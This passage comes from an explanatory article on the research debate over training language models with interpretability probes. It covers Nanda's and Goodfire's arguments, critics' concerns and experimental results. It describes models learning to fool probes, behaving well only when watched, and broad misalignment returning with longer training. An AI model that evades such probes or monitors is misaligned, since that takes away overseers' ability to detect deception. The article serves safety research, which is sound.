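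Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, answered in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Nanda argues that all training pushes a model toward an imperfect measure of what people want, and that whether internal activity is a worse target than behavior is an empirical question. Some goals may be easier to state in terms of internal activity, such as having a model act well for the right reasons and not because it knows it is being watched. Nanda also doubts that the check is yet worth protecting in all circumstances, because no existing lie detector is trustworthy.

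One critic replied in the comments that a developer who trains on behavior can still examine the model's written reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still examine the internal activity behind it. A developer who trains on that activity may have nothing deeper to examine. The critic also expects companies to adopt any useful technique that hasn't been proved harmful, and thinks the burden of proof should be reversed. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools, which may not all fail at once, and that researchers can only find out how dangerous the practice is by studying it. Nanda doesn't expect developers to use it on the largest models soon, partly because it would complicate their training systems.

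Goodfire accepts that directly penalizing a model whenever a probe detects something teaches the model to fool the probe, but argues that shaping what a model learns from each example is different. Nanda similarly says that an intervention has to be very strong if the model can do well on the training data only by defeating it. If the data also fit an acceptable lesson, the intervention only has to make the unwanted one less attractive. Nanda reports that CAFT "somewhat" works for this reason.

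The experiments support this only in part. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's models could have learned to give bad advice on only one subject, but the broad misalignment returned with longer training. Goodfire's hallucination work rewards a model according to what a detector finds, so the distinction does not settle whether that work is safe. As another safeguard, Prasad and colleagues had their reward probes read the activity of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new text, so the trained model could not raise its reward by changing its own activity. After training, the probes worked about equally well on the trained model. That is evidence against the critics' fear, but it comes from one behavior in one model of moderate size, and they say that more training could change the result. Detecting false claims is also a different problem from detecting deception.

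Goodfire suggests using some tools for training and others for testing. Training tools run at every step, so they must take little compute, while a test before release can be slow and thorough. Dembinsky and colleagues' results with heat maps are a reason for this separation, since the explanation methods most similar to the one used in training improved most. For the same reason, the testing tools need to work differently from the training tools. Goodfire concedes that its most successful tools all assume that activity breaks down into directions, so they could all miss something that a model represents in another way. It is more hopeful about models that learn to answer questions about another model's activity. Nanda lists as an open question whether those would still work on a model trained against a probe.
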